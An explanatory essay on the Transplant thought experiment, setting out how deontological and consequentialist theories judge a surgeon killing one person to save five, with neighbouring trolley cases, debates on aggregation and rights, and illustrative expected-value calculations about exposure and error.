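# Killing One to Save Many: How Deontology and Consequentialism Resolve the Case and Treat Long-Run Effects

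## What is the case, and what do the two theories disagree about?

Transplant is a thought experiment in which a surgeon can save five dying patients only by killing one healthy, unwilling person and using his organs. Philosophers use it to compare two families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge an act by its consequences, and utilitarians, the best-known branch of that family, conclude that the surgeon should operate if nothing is at stake except five lives against one. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, and they count this killing among them. Philosophers also disagree about how much the long-run effects of the surgeon's choice, which may last for centuries and are mostly unforeseeable, bear on what he ought to do now.

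In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon so skilled that the organs he transplants always take. Five of his patients will die unless they get organs today: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathises deeply but refuses. Thomson asks whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway, and reports that everyone to whom she had put the question said no.

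The idea comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined a scarce drug. One patient needs the whole supply to live, and five others could each live on a fifth of it. She thought doctors would give it to the five, with regret. She then asked why they may not kill somebody for spare parts, since one person dies and five live in both cases.

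### The two theories

Consequentialism, in its standard form, is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. The surgeon can operate or send the young man home, and a consequentialist needs to know only which choice has the better consequences. Utilitarianism measures consequences by the total well-being of everyone affected, with each person counted equally, so the young man's life matters as much as each patient's. To get this total, a utilitarian has to add up different people's gains and losses, which philosophers call aggregation. Five survivals and one death then amount to what Thomson calls "a net saving of four lives". A utilitarian who accepts this sum concludes that the surgeon must operate.

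Many consequentialists are not utilitarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* cites G. E. Moore, who counted beauty and knowledge as good in themselves, alongside pleasure. Others add fairness or respect for rights. The choice of values can change the verdict. Someone who thinks one killing is worse than five deaths from illness can condemn the operation and still hold that only consequences determine whether an act is right.

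Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. A deontologist can agree that five survivors are better than one and still hold that the surgeon may not kill one person to save five. The definition allows exceptions to this ban, and Foot was careful not to claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil.

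Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, is the central figure in deontology, but a deontologist need not be a Kantian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes three groups of deontologists. Each can cite Kant but can also argue without him. Some start from the agent's duty not to do wrong himself. Others, such as libertarians, start from the victim and argue from each person's exclusive right to his own body and labour. Contractualists ask which principles people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject.

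Many deontologists state the objection to the killing in terms of rights. A right is a claim against other people that puts them under a duty. Foot borrowed the jurist John Salmond's distinction between negative rights, which are rights not to be harmed, and positive rights, which are rights to be helped. The young man has a negative right that the surgeon not kill him. If the five patients have any right, it is a positive right to treatment. Thomson accepts the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's slogan that rights "trump" utilities. On this view, maximising utility is not enough to justify infringing a right.

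### The neighbouring cases

Philosophers usually discuss Transplant alongside cases with similar numbers of lives lost and saved, because if people judge these cases differently, the numbers alone cannot explain their verdicts.

In Foot's own paper, rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected most readers to be appalled by this. To check whether the corruption of justice was the whole reason, she imagined a private individual killing the innocent man and passing him off as the criminal, and she thought the idea was still horrifying.

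Foot paired the case of the judge with that of a runaway tram's driver, who cannot stop the tram but can choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one. In Thomson's later version, called Switch, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto the one. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may throw it. By 2008 she had come to think that he may not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* records.

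Replacing the driver with a bystander introduces the distinction between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Many deontologists rely on this distinction and hold that doing harm is harder to justify. A driver who stays on course runs over five men, while a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets them die. In Transplant, the surgeon kills if he operates and lets die if he does not. A person can also do harm by staying still, as when an actor spoils a play by staying at home, and might allow harm by acting, as when a benefactor lets a child starve by phoning a lawyer to cancel a payment, though philosophers dispute how to classify such examples. The distinction is also separate from intention, since a man can deliberately let a child drown for the inheritance.

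The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, concerns intention. Under the doctrine, one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when one may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the traditional conditions. The act itself must be good or at least indifferent, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good effect must be great enough to make up for the harm.

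Foot brought out the difference by adding a detail to her two cases. If the man on the side track finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and clings on as the tram goes by, the driver does not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge needs his victim dead, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him. The surgeon is nearer to the judge than to the driver, although strictly he needs only the young man's heart and lungs, not his death. Defenders of the doctrine would reply that taking a man's heart is too close to killing him for the difference to count, but they have had trouble explaining how close the two must be.

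Thomson introduced Footbridge in 1976. A trolley is heading for five workmen, and only a heavy weight dropped in its path will stop it. A very large man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track, and a small shove would send him over. Everybody Thomson asked said that one may not push him. Lillehammer, in the later collection *The Trolley Problem*, notes that the case has the advantage of removing professional roles. A surgeon has duties to his patients and a judge has duties to the law, and someone might suspect that these duties explain the verdicts. The person on the bridge has no such role. Why people judge Switch differently from Footbridge and Transplant has long been disputed.

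In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America when he arrives in a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captives are a random group of local people, and the shooting is meant as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the rest go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Seizing a gun would get everyone killed, and the captives are begging Jim to accept.

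Williams supposed that the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should shoot, but he objected that utilitarians find this answer obvious. He thought they do so because they hold a person as responsible for what he knowingly fails to prevent as for what he does, and so miss the special responsibility each of us has for his own acts. Another difference from Transplant is that the captive Jim shoots was about to die anyway, whereas the young man in the clinic would have gone home.

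### Preventing deaths and preventing killings

Discussions of these cases often confuse the question of whether one may kill a person to prevent five deaths with the question of whether one may kill a person to prevent five killings. In Thomson's original version, Transplant raises only the first question, because the patients are dying of organ failure. The judge and Jim face the second, because a mob or a soldier will kill if they refuse to kill one person.

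The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism varies Transplant so that the five patients need organs because somebody tried to murder each of them. If the surgeon operates, there will be one killing instead of five. The change makes no difference in itself to a standard utilitarian, since a patient loses the same life whether the cause is poison or disease. But it removes the objection of a consequentialist who condemned the operation on the ground that one killing is worse than five natural deaths, because operating now leads to fewer killings as well as fewer deaths. According to the entry, most people still think the operation is wrong.

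Anyone who agrees with them needs the idea of a side constraint, which comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A side constraint is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, not itself a goal to promote. Notes on Nozick from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff in the position of Foot's judge. The innocent man's rights restrict what the sheriff may do, and the sheriff does not decide whether to respect them by calculating the effects. Applied to the surgeon, "do not kill" forbids him to save lives by killing, but does not tell him to minimize the number of killings in the world.

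Philosophers often call such a limit agent-relative. A reason is agent-relative if stating it fully requires referring back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. "That there be fewer killings" is an agent-neutral aim, which the surgeon shares with the nurse and anyone else who could help. "That I not kill" is agent-relative. The surgeon would violate it by operating, but the nurse who refused to hand him the scalpel would have complied with hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that Derek Parfit, who coined the two terms, applied the distinction to theories. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral. Some consequentialists allow agent-relative values, so that the surgeon may rank the outcome in which he kills as worse from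 his own perspective. Other philosophers reply that such a theory is no longer consequentialist.

Thomson thinks the surgeon plainly must not cut up the young man, even if doing so would reduce the number of people he himself kills. In one version of Transplant, the surgeon was overworked and careless last autumn and gave the five patients a chemical that has since destroyed their lungs, kidneys and hearts. In another, he poisoned them on purpose because they had named him in their wills, and he now repents. Either way, he will have killed five people if they die, but only one if he cuts up the young man. If Thomson is right that he still must not operate, the constraint governs what he may do to the young man today, and he may not violate it to reduce the total number of people he has killed. She saw that this is puzzling, and asked, "Why should the present tense matter so much?"

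### What the story holds fixed

Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) observe that many debates in ethics depend on idealised cases in which the agent has perfect information about the effects of the choice. Transplant is such a case. Thomson guarantees that the operations will work and that the five will otherwise die. Later versions add that the patients will emerge healthy, that the source of the organs will stay secret, and that nobody will catch the surgeon. In these versions, the surgeon knows all this with high probability, even though other people must help him operate. They also exclude any relevant consequence beyond the five rescues and the one death. Williams warned that examples of this sort arbitrarily restrict the available courses of action and leave out how the agent got into the situation. He used them anyway, because we cannot discuss conduct without imagining situations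 somewhat different from the actual one.

The young man's refusal is also part of the case. Thomson notes that any plausible theory of rights must let people waive them, so a willing donor would present a different problem.

If the transplants might fail, the surgeon has to choose under risk. Consequentialists usually compare options by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that each organ has a 60 per cent chance of taking, that a patient whose organ fails will die, and that only lives count. Operating then gives 5 × 0.6 = 3 expected survivors among the six people, and sending the young man home gives 1. If the chance is 15 per cent, operating gives only 0.75, so sending him home has the higher expected value. The two options are equal at 20 per cent. A deontologist cannot use this calculation to decide what the constraint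 requires, and has to work out separately whether a ban on killing also bans imposing some chance of death.

If the killing isn't kept secret, people who hear about the clinic may stop going to doctors, and a utilitarian has to count the resulting illness against operating. A deontologist who objects because the killing violates the young man's right thinks it is wrong whether or not anyone finds out.

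The exclusion of further effects is the least realistic of these assumptions. Any of the six might have descendants, and the survivors' actions will affect people who never hear of the surgeon. Classical utilitarians count all consequences, however distant in time or place, so the net gain of four lives is at most part of their total. A deontologist has to say whether a death three generations later, which would not have happened had the surgeon chosen otherwise, is a harm he did, a harm he allowed, or no concern of his.

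## Why does utilitarianism favour killing the one?

The utilitarian argument for the operation has four premises.

1. Each person's well-being counts equally.
2. We can add the gains and losses of different people into one total.
3. The right act is the one with the best total.
4. Whether the surgeon brings a death about or fails to prevent it makes no difference in itself.

Suppose that each of the six would get the same amount of well-being, w, from the rest of his life. If the surgeon operates, five people live and the total is 5w. If he sends the young man home, the total is w. By the first premise, the young man's w is worth no more than a patient's, and by the second, the surgeon can weigh the five patients' combined well-being against the young man's. By the fourth, he can't give the young man's death extra weight just because he would cause it. Operating produces 4w more well-being,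 so by the third premise he must operate.

The assumption of equal amounts matters because utilitarians count well-being rather than lives. If each of the five patients had five good years left and the young man had fifty, operating would save 25 good years and take away 50, so a utilitarian would forbid it. Critics who use Transplant against utilitarianism therefore assume that all six people have about the same amount to lose.

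Much of the argument's appeal comes from benevolence. J. J. C. Smart, the Australian philosopher who wrote the first half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, once thought that the utilitarian principle simply expressed goodwill towards everyone, so anyone who rejected it had to be hard-hearted, confused, or in the grip of tradition or religion. Few people would dispute the first premise here, since the surgeon has no friend or relative among the six. Some consequentialists weaken the third premise and require only that an act's consequences be good enough. This would excuse a surgeon who refused to operate, but most people want a moral theory to forbid the operation, and the weaker premise would not. Critics have attacked the second and fourth premises hardest.

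### Adding up different people's lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls explains the second premise as a mistaken extension of ordinary prudence. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation today for the sake of healthy years later, because he will be the one who enjoys them. Rawls thinks that classical utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and satisfies as many as he can. But nobody lives all six of the lives in Transplant. The young man loses his life and gets none of what the five gain. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," Rawls concludes. Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons, and Nozick used a similar thought to defend side constraints.

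Rawls's objection rules out only one way of justifying adding up people's welfare, which is to treat society as one big person. A utilitarian may have another reason for adding it up. Rawls held that the right principles for a society are the ones its members would agree to in a fair initial situation, and at this stage of the book he granted that they might agree to some form of utilitarianism, since he had not yet shown otherwise.

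The American philosopher John Taurek denied that the larger number is itself a good reason to save the five. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) uses Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either five patients or one patient who needs the whole supply, whom Taurek calls David. Taurek argued that if David owns the drug, he may take it without wronging any of the five. If the drug belongs to someone who knows and likes David, the owner may give it to him. But liking David could not cancel a real duty to save the five. An army doctor who owes the drug to five soldiers, for example, may not give it to a foreign friend just because he prefers to. Taurek inferred that the drug's owner never had a duty to save the five.

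Taurek imagines David being told that five deaths are worse than one and answering, "Worse for whom?" For each of the five it would be worse if the five died, and for David it would be worse if he did, but no one suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because the five would be worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people's losses for what each loss means to the person who suffers it. An owner who has no favourite among the six should therefore flip a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. Taurek said he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

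If Taurek is right, the utilitarian argument fails even before we consider whether killing is wrong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that if David may save himself rather than five strangers, it is because the life is his own. This permission is agent-relative, so it does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing. The permission to save someone we love can likewise depend on how much we would lose. Without some such limit on these permissions, Taurek has to say that we have no duty to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, since the second stranger might permissibly have saved his own arm. Taurek accepted this conclusion, but I doubt many readers will, and Parfit could think of nobody else who held the view.

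Parfit also answered the complaint that a sum of suffering makes no sense because no one feels it. A person might reasonably judge that fifty headaches over his life would be worse than one migraine, although he never feels all fifty at once. If that total makes sense, so does the total when fifty people have one headache each. Parfit also thought that equal concern supports saving the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that tossing a coin has some merit, since it gives everyone a chance, but thought that the extra lives outweigh it.

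A recent version of this reply directs Rawls's charge back at utilitarianism's critics. In *Separate people have independent value*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) concedes that it would be obscene to care only about total welfare, as if choosing between two lives were like choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. His ideal utilitarian has a separate desire for each person's well-being, and feels a different loss depending on who dies. Separate desires add up, so someone who wants a walk and also wants some chocolate would rather have both than only one. Chappell argues that if we think the fifth patient's survival makes the outcome no better once four have survived, we have stopped caring about the fifth patient.

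This seems to me a good answer to the claim that utilitarians must treat people as replaceable. It is weaker against the complaint that the young man is killed for benefits that go entirely to others. Chappell doubts that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within one life, but that is exactly what he and Rawls disagree about. He also argues mainly against someone whose only wish is that the worst-off should do better. That isn't Taurek's position, because Taurek expressly declined to say that one must spare whoever faces the greatest pain.

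Adding up harms becomes harder to accept when they differ in size. In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argues that consequentialists should accept that the killing is permissible for some finite number of headaches. One death, he suggests, is less bad than some very large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a still larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If each step holds, and if "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is better than enough headaches.

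To resist the conclusion, a consequentialist has to break the chain somewhere or give up transitivity. Breaking it at the top means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity allows odd cases such as Norcross's trolley driver, who can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Each option is better than one alternative and worse than the other, so whatever he picks, he should have picked something else. Norcross adds that we already seem to trade lives for convenience, since we sometimes think it better to raise a speed limit even though a few more people will die.

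The harms in Transplant are all deaths, so the utilitarian needs only the claim that five deaths are worse than one. A person can believe that while doubting that any number of headaches could be as bad as one death. Parfit left room for such a position by suggesting that we might have a duty to prevent one great harm even when many small harms would together be worse, because the urgency of people's claims does not always match the badness of outcomes.

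A deontologist can also distinguish what is worse from what one ought to do. Benjamin Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, argues that deontologists can accept a duty to give the drug to the five. He thinks that each of the six has a right to be rescued that other rights can override, and that the duty to save the greater number rests on these rights rather than on total well-being. Someone with a view like his can reject Taurek's proposal to flip a coin and still think that the young man's right not to be killed defeats any claim the patients have to his organs. So even if five deaths are worse than one, the utilitarian still has to show that the surgeon may kill to prevent them.

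### Killing and failing to save

The fourth premise follows from a broader idea about value. As Williams explains in his half of the book, consequentialists give ultimate value to states of affairs. An act then matters for what the world will contain if the agent does it, compared with if he does not. It cannot matter in itself whether he causes a death, lets it happen or leaves it to somebody else. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and it is what he objected to in the utilitarian's treatment of Jim. He also sees it as impartiality taken to an extreme. Most moralists agree that "it's me" is no reason for a benefit to go to me, and the consequentialist adds that it is no reason for me to avoid doing the harm myself.

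Williams illustrates his objection to this with the example of George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue it more zealously. A utilitarian tells George to take the job, which Williams thinks is the wrong answer. George has built part of his life around certain convictions, and the utilitarian asks him to treat them as one source of satisfaction among many and give them up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and the commitments he most deeply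 identifies with.

The objection doesn't fully apply to the surgeon. Williams says his distinction depends less on action and inaction than on the difference between my projects and someone else's. A rival chemist would do the research if George declined, and Pedro would shoot the captives if Jim declined. But the five patients are dying of disease, not because of someone else's project, so the surgeon cannot complain that he has become an instrument of another man's plans. He might still say that killing a patient would betray everything he became a doctor to do, but it would be strange to put this first when most people object to the operation because of what it does to the young man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry, that deontologists who start from the agent's duty to keep his own conduct clean show a morally unattractive concern with themselves.

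Utilitarians accuse the person who refuses to kill of self-indulgent squeamishness, because he lets five people die to avoid a horrible experience. Williams admits the charge is powerful, but he thinks it works only on someone who already looks at his revulsion from the outside, as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings. A surgeon who believes the killing is wrong takes his revulsion as a sign of that belief, and calling him squeamish does not show that the belief is false.

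I think the better consequentialist reply is to ask what purpose the distinction between doing and allowing serves. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* gives two everyday examples of it: failing to make a donation that would save a life seems quite unlike killing, and we hold people more responsible for cleaning up their own messes than anyone else's. A utilitarian can welcome such habits, because someone who is prepared to kill is usually more dangerous than someone who fails to give, and the person who made a mess is often well placed to clear it up. On this account, the distinction is a useful guide in ordinary life but doesn't matter when the killing is guaranteed to save more people than it harms, since a patient who dies of heart failure loses as much as the young man would.

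Utilitarians can also point out that the line is hard to draw. Besides omissions, deontologists have distinguished cases in which an agent removes a defence he had provided, helps someone else cause a death, redirects a threat, or hastens a death that was coming anyway. It may seem strange that lives should depend on such classifications. But the operation isn't a borderline case, because cutting out a healthy man's heart is killing him on any account. A deontologist may be sure of that even if he can't classify every case of switching off a ventilator.

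Some consequentialists have tried to keep the distinction between killing and failing to save by recognising a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theorist can forbid the killing, because no duty to save the five conflicts with the duty not to kill the one. But it is unclear why someone who judges acts by their outcomes would accept only the first duty.

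### The young man's right

A utilitarian can accept that the young man has a right to his life. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill said that a person has a right to something when society ought to protect their possession of it. The only reason he could give for this protection was general utility, but he thought the utility involved was unusually weighty. Nobody can do without security, since stronger people could otherwise take everything else we value. Mill thought this explains why rights feel so much more binding than ordinary considerations of advantage.

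Mill's account allows exceptions to rights. He thought that to save a life it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him work. He did not discuss killing for organs, and he could have said that a society which allowed it would destroy the security that rights exist to protect. In Transplant, however, the killing stays secret and nobody loses trust in doctors. Mill's reason for protecting the young man must then be weighed against the same kind of reason for saving the five, and the young man's right provides no additional reason to spare him.

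Rawls describes this as the standard utilitarian treatment of justice. Utilitarians regard common-sense rights as secondary rules that are useful to follow for the most part and to break only in exceptional circumstances. They can even approve of excessive zeal for rights, because it counteracts people's natural tendency to violate them too readily. In Rawls's view, this reduces our convictions about justice to "a socially useful illusion". A Millian would object to the word "illusion", since both the protection and the reasons for it are real. Still, the young man's protection depends on its usefulness to everyone else.

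Judging rules instead of individual acts does not clearly help. H. J. McCloskey, whom Smart discusses, argued that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one, in which case a rule utilitarian would have to endorse injustice too.

### The intuition that the killing is monstrous

McCloskey's best-known example puts a sheriff in the position of Foot's judge, with hundreds of lives at stake. Utilitarians usually reply that the sheriff might be found out, but McCloskey gave him first-rate evidence that he would not be. Smart accepted that a critic can always strengthen the story until the utilitarian has to agree that the sheriff must frame an innocent man. McCloskey had written that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was "happy" to adopt this solution. Smart replied that he was not happy about it and hoped that such a case would never occur, but that he was also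 unhappy with letting hundreds of people die painfully when the sheriff could have prevented it.

Smart explains our horror by saying that we would rightly dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do such a thing. Even if the act were right, it would show a toughness that could make him very dangerous if he were tempted to do wrong. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be someone who is sometimes too squeamish to do the right utilitarian act, and to live among such people. In Transplant, this means we can judge the surgeon separately from the operation. It would be good for surgeons to find the operation unthinkable, even though a good surgeon would then probably fail to perform it in the one case where it was for the best.

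This leaves open how much evidence the horror provides. Smart was inclined to say "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness" and to test particular feelings against the general principle. He admitted that this method has a weakness, because our upbringing may have given us our approval of the principle as well as our feeling that the killing is wrong. McCloskey's sheriff case made him somewhat sympathetic to the opposite method of testing the principle against particular feelings, and he suspected that no ethical system would ever satisfy all of our feelings.

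Other utilitarians have looked for specific faults in the intuition, such as status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. It is luck that the young man has healthy organs and the others do not, yet we treat this distribution as if it had moral authority and easily overlook the five who will die under it. Suppose the six had to choose a policy before any of them knew who would be healthy, with an equal chance of being each person. Each would have a 5/6 chance of living if the surgeon would operate and a 1/6 chance if he would not, so all six would have reason to choose the operation.

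A deontologist can accept these figures and still deny that they justify the killing. The young man never made the agreement. He knows who he is, and he has refused. The argument also treats his heart and lungs as part of a common stock of organs that luck has distributed badly, but someone who believes people have rights over their own bodies will say they were never part of that stock. Calling the ban on killing a bias in favour of the status quo assumes that he has no special claim to his own organs. I think the charge does have some force as a reminder, because the case tells us a good deal about the man at his check-up and makes it easy to reduce the five patients to a list of organs.

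Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, offered a different diagnosis based on experiments. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas, which the researchers classed as "personal" (including Footbridge and a case of taking one person's organs to save five) or "impersonal" (including Switch). The personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene argued that typical deontological judgements come from quick emotional reactions, which philosophers then rationalise with theories about rights. Our ancestors could only hurt each other at close range, so it would not be surprising if these reactions responded to close, personal violence. But physical closeness doesn't make a killing worse, so if closeness is what triggers our horror at the surgeon, Greene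 thinks we should discount that horror and give more weight to slower reasoning about how many lives are saved.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this argument depends on the claim that the intuition responds to a morally irrelevant feature. No brain scan can show that a feature is morally irrelevant, so he concluded that the scans add nothing to the argument. We have to judge relevance by reflection, relying on other moral intuitions. Berker also doubted that the "personal" cases are the ones deontologists condemn. In an example he took from Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will then strike and kill someone else. The harm is as personal as in many of Greene's cases, yet the push seems permissible to many people.

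Transplant gives Berker's second point some support. Suppose the surgeon could kill the young man by pressing a button in another room, and a colleague would remove the organs. Anyone who still thinks this is wrong is responding to something besides closeness, perhaps to the use of the man's body without his consent. Greene would need a separate argument that this other factor is irrelevant too. Berker added that an evolutionary explanation threatens both sides, because natural selection presumably also shaped our intuition that more deaths are worse than fewer.

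## Do the side effects of the killing change the utilitarian verdict?

The argument for operating is based only on the five lives saved and the one lost. In a real clinic, the surgeon could foresee other effects. Patients might stop seeing doctors, other surgeons might copy him, and he might find a second killing easier than the first. Utilitarians count these effects like any others, and many have argued that they reverse the verdict.

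### Alarm and danger

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded classical utilitarianism, divided the harm of a crime into two kinds. The primary mischief falls on identifiable people. When a robber attacks a traveller, it includes the traveller's fright and lost money, and the loss to a creditor whom he can no longer pay. The secondary mischief falls on the wider community, on people nobody could name in advance. It consists of alarm, the distress people feel when they hear of the robbery and think of their own journeys, and danger, the actual chance that this robbery will lead to others.

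Bentham argued that one robbery leads to others by example, even though a thief gains nothing from someone else's theft. A robbery may give people the idea and make it look easy. Every robber who visibly escapes punishment also makes punishment seem less certain, and every robber shows that he does not share the public's indignation, so the next one has less shame to fear. Some of the danger also comes from the robber himself, who may rob again.

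In Transplant, the primary mischief is the young man's death and his family's loss. The alarm is the fear felt by everyone who now hesitates to get a check-up, and the danger is the chance that this surgeon or another will kill again. Bentham thought that the alarm from a robbery, though milder for each person than the primary mischief, was much greater in total because it reached so many people. If the same is true of a killing in a clinic, the fear could outweigh the net gain of four lives.

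Bentham also saw that alarm and danger can occur separately. A false report of a robbery causes alarm without danger, and a neighbourhood may be about to suffer robberies without knowing it. A killing that stayed secret would cause no alarm and set no example, but the surgeon might still become more dangerous.

Secondary effects can also count in favor of an act. Bentham's example is punishment, which hurts the criminal but discourages other people from crime. This is a problem for a utilitarian who hopes that side effects will rule out killing innocent people. If a judge executes an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty, the execution may deter crime as much as a just one would.

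### Replies to the sheriff case

Utilitarians developed the appeal to side effects largely to answer McCloskey's case of the sheriff and the innocent man. Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, summarises Kai Nielsen's 1972 version of the appeal. Nielsen thought the truth would eventually come out. People would then stop trusting verdicts, mobs would learn that threats work, and less scrupulous judges would feel free to convict innocent people for worse reasons. So a utilitarian who looked beyond the immediate riot could tell the sheriff to refuse.

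T. L. S. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, was less concerned with showing that utilitarianism always agrees with common sense. He argued that McCloskey's examples are often fanciful, which makes them much less forceful. He also expected some conflict with ordinary moral feeling, since a theory that never conflicted with it could not be used to criticise it. But he thought utilitarians have more room for the feelings McCloskey relied on than McCloskey realised. Sprigge considered it absurd to escape the objection by judging rules instead of acts, and he defended unmodified act utilitarianism, which judges each act directly by whether it has the best consequences.

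Sprigge's complaint about fanciful cases is reasonable if the question is how far to trust our reactions to them. Our moral feelings developed in a world where people who kill for the greater good are often wrong about the good and often get caught. The complaint is a weaker reply to someone who asks what utilitarianism implies, because a theory of what makes acts right has to apply to unlikely acts too.

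In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) respond to Transplant by appealing to risk. If news of the killing got out, many more than five people might die for lack of diagnosis or treatment. Even if the killing would have the best outcome, a surgeon could hardly know this. A utilitarian who judges acts by expected value can therefore call the operation reckless, while admitting that reckless acts sometimes turn out well by luck.

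### A worked example

How much risk of exposure makes the operation reckless depends on how many lives are at stake. The figures here are illustrative and count only deaths. Suppose each of the five transplants has a 70 per cent chance of success. Operating then saves 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 lives on average and kills one person, for a gain of 2.5 lives. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the public finds out, and that 400 people would then die because they put off seeing a doctor. That is one person in every 50,000 in a country of 20 million. The risk of exposure adds 0.01 × 400 = 4 deaths on average, which turns the gain of 2.5 lives into a loss of 1.5, so on these figures the surgeon should send the young man home.

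If *s* is the chance that each transplant succeeds, *p* the chance of exposure and *L* the number of deaths that exposure would cause, the expected gain from operating is 5*s* − 1 − *pL* lives. Small changes in any of these values can alter the verdict.

| Success of each transplant | Chance of exposure | Deaths if exposed | Expected gain in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 400 | +2.5 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 400 | +0.5 |
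| 70% | 1% | 400 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 400 | 0 |
| 70% | 1% | 100 | +1.5 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 10,000 | −7.5 |

With a 70 per cent success rate and 400 deaths if the killing is exposed, the verdict changes at a 0.625 per cent chance of exposure. Nobody could estimate that chance to a fraction of a per cent. The surgeon also needs helpers, and each one adds to the risk. If ten members of staff each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 1 per cent, which is above the threshold. Utilitarians emphasise disasters because, as the last row of the table shows, even a very unlikely exposure can decide the verdict if it would do enough damage.

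The risk of error may matter more than the risk of exposure. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell point out that most people who conclude that a murder would be for the best are mistaken, and that the surgeon should treat this as evidence that he may be mistaken too. Suppose that surgeons who reach this conclusion are right only one time in ten, and that otherwise the organs save nobody, perhaps because the diagnosis was wrong. Operating would then save 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 lives on average and kill one person, so it would be wrong even with no chance of exposure. The surgeon would have to be right about 29 per cent of the time for the expected number of lives saved to equal the one lost. A utilitarian can use this argument against a secret killing, because secrecy does not make the surgeon's judgement more reliable.

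The calculation should also include the killing's effect on the surgeon's character. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart counts the brutalisation of those who order and carry out atrocities among the immense side effects. One operation is a much smaller matter, but a surgeon who has killed one patient for good reasons may become willing to kill another for weaker ones.

These calculations show that, in realistic conditions, a utilitarian can have strong grounds for refusing to operate, but those grounds depend on the figures. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell recognise this, and suggest that utilitarians would probably do better to make doctors firmly unwilling to murder than to leave them open to murder whenever it seems best.

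### Two levels of moral thinking

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned in childhood, such as not killing and not lying, and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians from the facts, without relying on those principles. They use critical thinking to select the principles whose general acceptance would do the most good, and to decide what to do when those principles conflict.

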